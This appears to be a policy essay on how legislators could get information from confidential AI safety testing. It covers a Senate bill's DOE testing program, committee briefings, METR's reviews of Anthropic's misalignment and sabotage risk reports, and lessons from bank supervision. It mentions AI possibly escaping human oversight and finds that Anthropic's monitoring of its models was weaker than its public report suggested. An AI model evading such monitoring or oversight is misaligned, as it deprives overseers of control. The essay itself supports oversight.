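Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, that would create a Department of Energy program to test advanced AI, with some of the tests classified. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, each participating company would get "a formal report" on the risks and safety measures tested, and the program would "assist Congress" in judging whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight. The company would therefore receive the findings on its own model, while a committee would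 get help with a much broader question.

### Briefings for a few committees

Congress already requires private briefings on intelligence. The President must tell the intelligence committees about covert actions, and in exceptional cases may tell only eight senior members of Congress. A similar law for AI could require officials to brief named committees, without being asked, within 30 days of finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold or of a company releasing a model against their advice.

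Choosing the committees would be difficult. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, which runs the classified cyber tests, while the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee oversee NIST. If each committee heard only from the agency it already oversees, none might learn that a model was dangerous in both cybersecurity and biology.

Officials could also comply with such a law while revealing very little, for example by giving a reassuring talk and taking their slides away with them. Congress could require them to leave a written report in a secure room and to tell all members that a briefing had taken place. Members outside the committee could then at least ask it whether it was satisfied.

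The FRONTIER Act could make informal briefings harder. It requires the Under Secretary to restrict companies' confidential risk reports to "personnel with a specific need to know". An official could cite that wording to refuse a request from an individual lawmaker.

Britain appears to have no published bill for compulsory testing, so MPs have no reporting clause to debate. If a future law only forced companies to hand over their models, ministers would get better evidence, but MPs would still depend on ministers to share it. Ministers would, however, find it harder to argue that they must say little to keep companies cooperating.

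Parliament could use such a law to send results about security to the Intelligence and Security Committee and the rest to the business committee. It could go further and let AISI report directly to Parliament. The head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, is an officer of the House of Commons and decides what to investigate. With similar independence, AISI's directors would be freer to publish, though the intelligence agencies might share less with them.

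### An outsider who sees the redacted pages

An outsider who has read secret evidence can tell legislators something about it. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in October 2026.

That August, Anthropic had published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models. In one section, Anthropic argued that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. METR examined the argument and published its conclusions on 20 October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

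METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without publishing the examples, METR corrected the overly favorable view of the monitoring that a senator would have gotten from the public report alone.

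This correction may matter more than METR's agreement that the risk was low. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that protection weakens as the model becomes more capable. Anthropic will then have to rely more on monitoring, the safeguard that looked worse to METR after it saw the withheld examples.

Legislators now know that the examples exist, so a committee can ask Anthropic for them in private. They still do not know how serious the examples were or whether Anthropic has fixed the problems.

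For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public would not. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) included a section on the redactions planned for the public version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) promised to update its review if Anthropic changed the public version in ways that materially affected METR's opinions. Without such a promise, a company could get a favorable review and then publish a materially different report.

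METR also studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies. METR stated near the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions. A legislator can learn from that sentence whether the redactions are a concern.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on Anthropic, which chose to show METR the unredacted material and could refuse next time. METR therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, as the government institutes do, although METR's October review was critical. Outsiders also cannot check how METR interpreted the examples. The examples may have been unusual, and another reviewer with the same access might have been less worried by them.

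A law could guarantee a reviewer access, as the FRONTIER Act would for verification organisations. The verifier would have to certify that its full report leaves out nothing material, but the developer would publish a redacted copy. Congress could also require the verifier to state publicly, as METR has, whether the redactions matter. This would be especially useful because the bill lets companies redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could easily include examples of monitoring that failed.

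The White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the auditors report only to the companies and the White House, Congress will learn little from them. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for compulsory audits and for evaluations that were both independent and "transparent".

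### What bank supervisors keep secret

Bank supervision is a useful comparison because supervisors also find weaknesses they do not want to announce. American examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5, and the bank may not publish its rating. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption that allows examination reports to be withheld.

Bank supervisors still publish a good deal. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, regularly reports the number and combined size of the banks it considers problems, without naming them. The Federal Reserve names the large banks in its stress tests, which estimate how each would cope with a severe recession. AI institutes could similarly publish scores for named models on common tests while keeping particular weaknesses confidential.

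Confidential supervision can also leave the public unaware of serious trouble. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the review the Federal Reserve published that April. Most depositors did not know about these findings. The review let Congress see what the supervisors had known and how slowly they had acted. A law on AI testing could require a similar review after a serious incident and set a deadline for the government to publish what its evaluators had found.

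Secrecy can protect a weak bank, which can fail if people hear that it is weak and withdraw their money. An AI model's safeguards do not get worse when customers leave, so AI institutes have less reason to keep results secret once the developer has fixed a weakness.

Bank supervisors can also examine a bank without its permission and order it to fix what they find. AISI and CAISI lack such powers over AI companies, so when they keep a finding confidential, the public has to trust the company to act on it.
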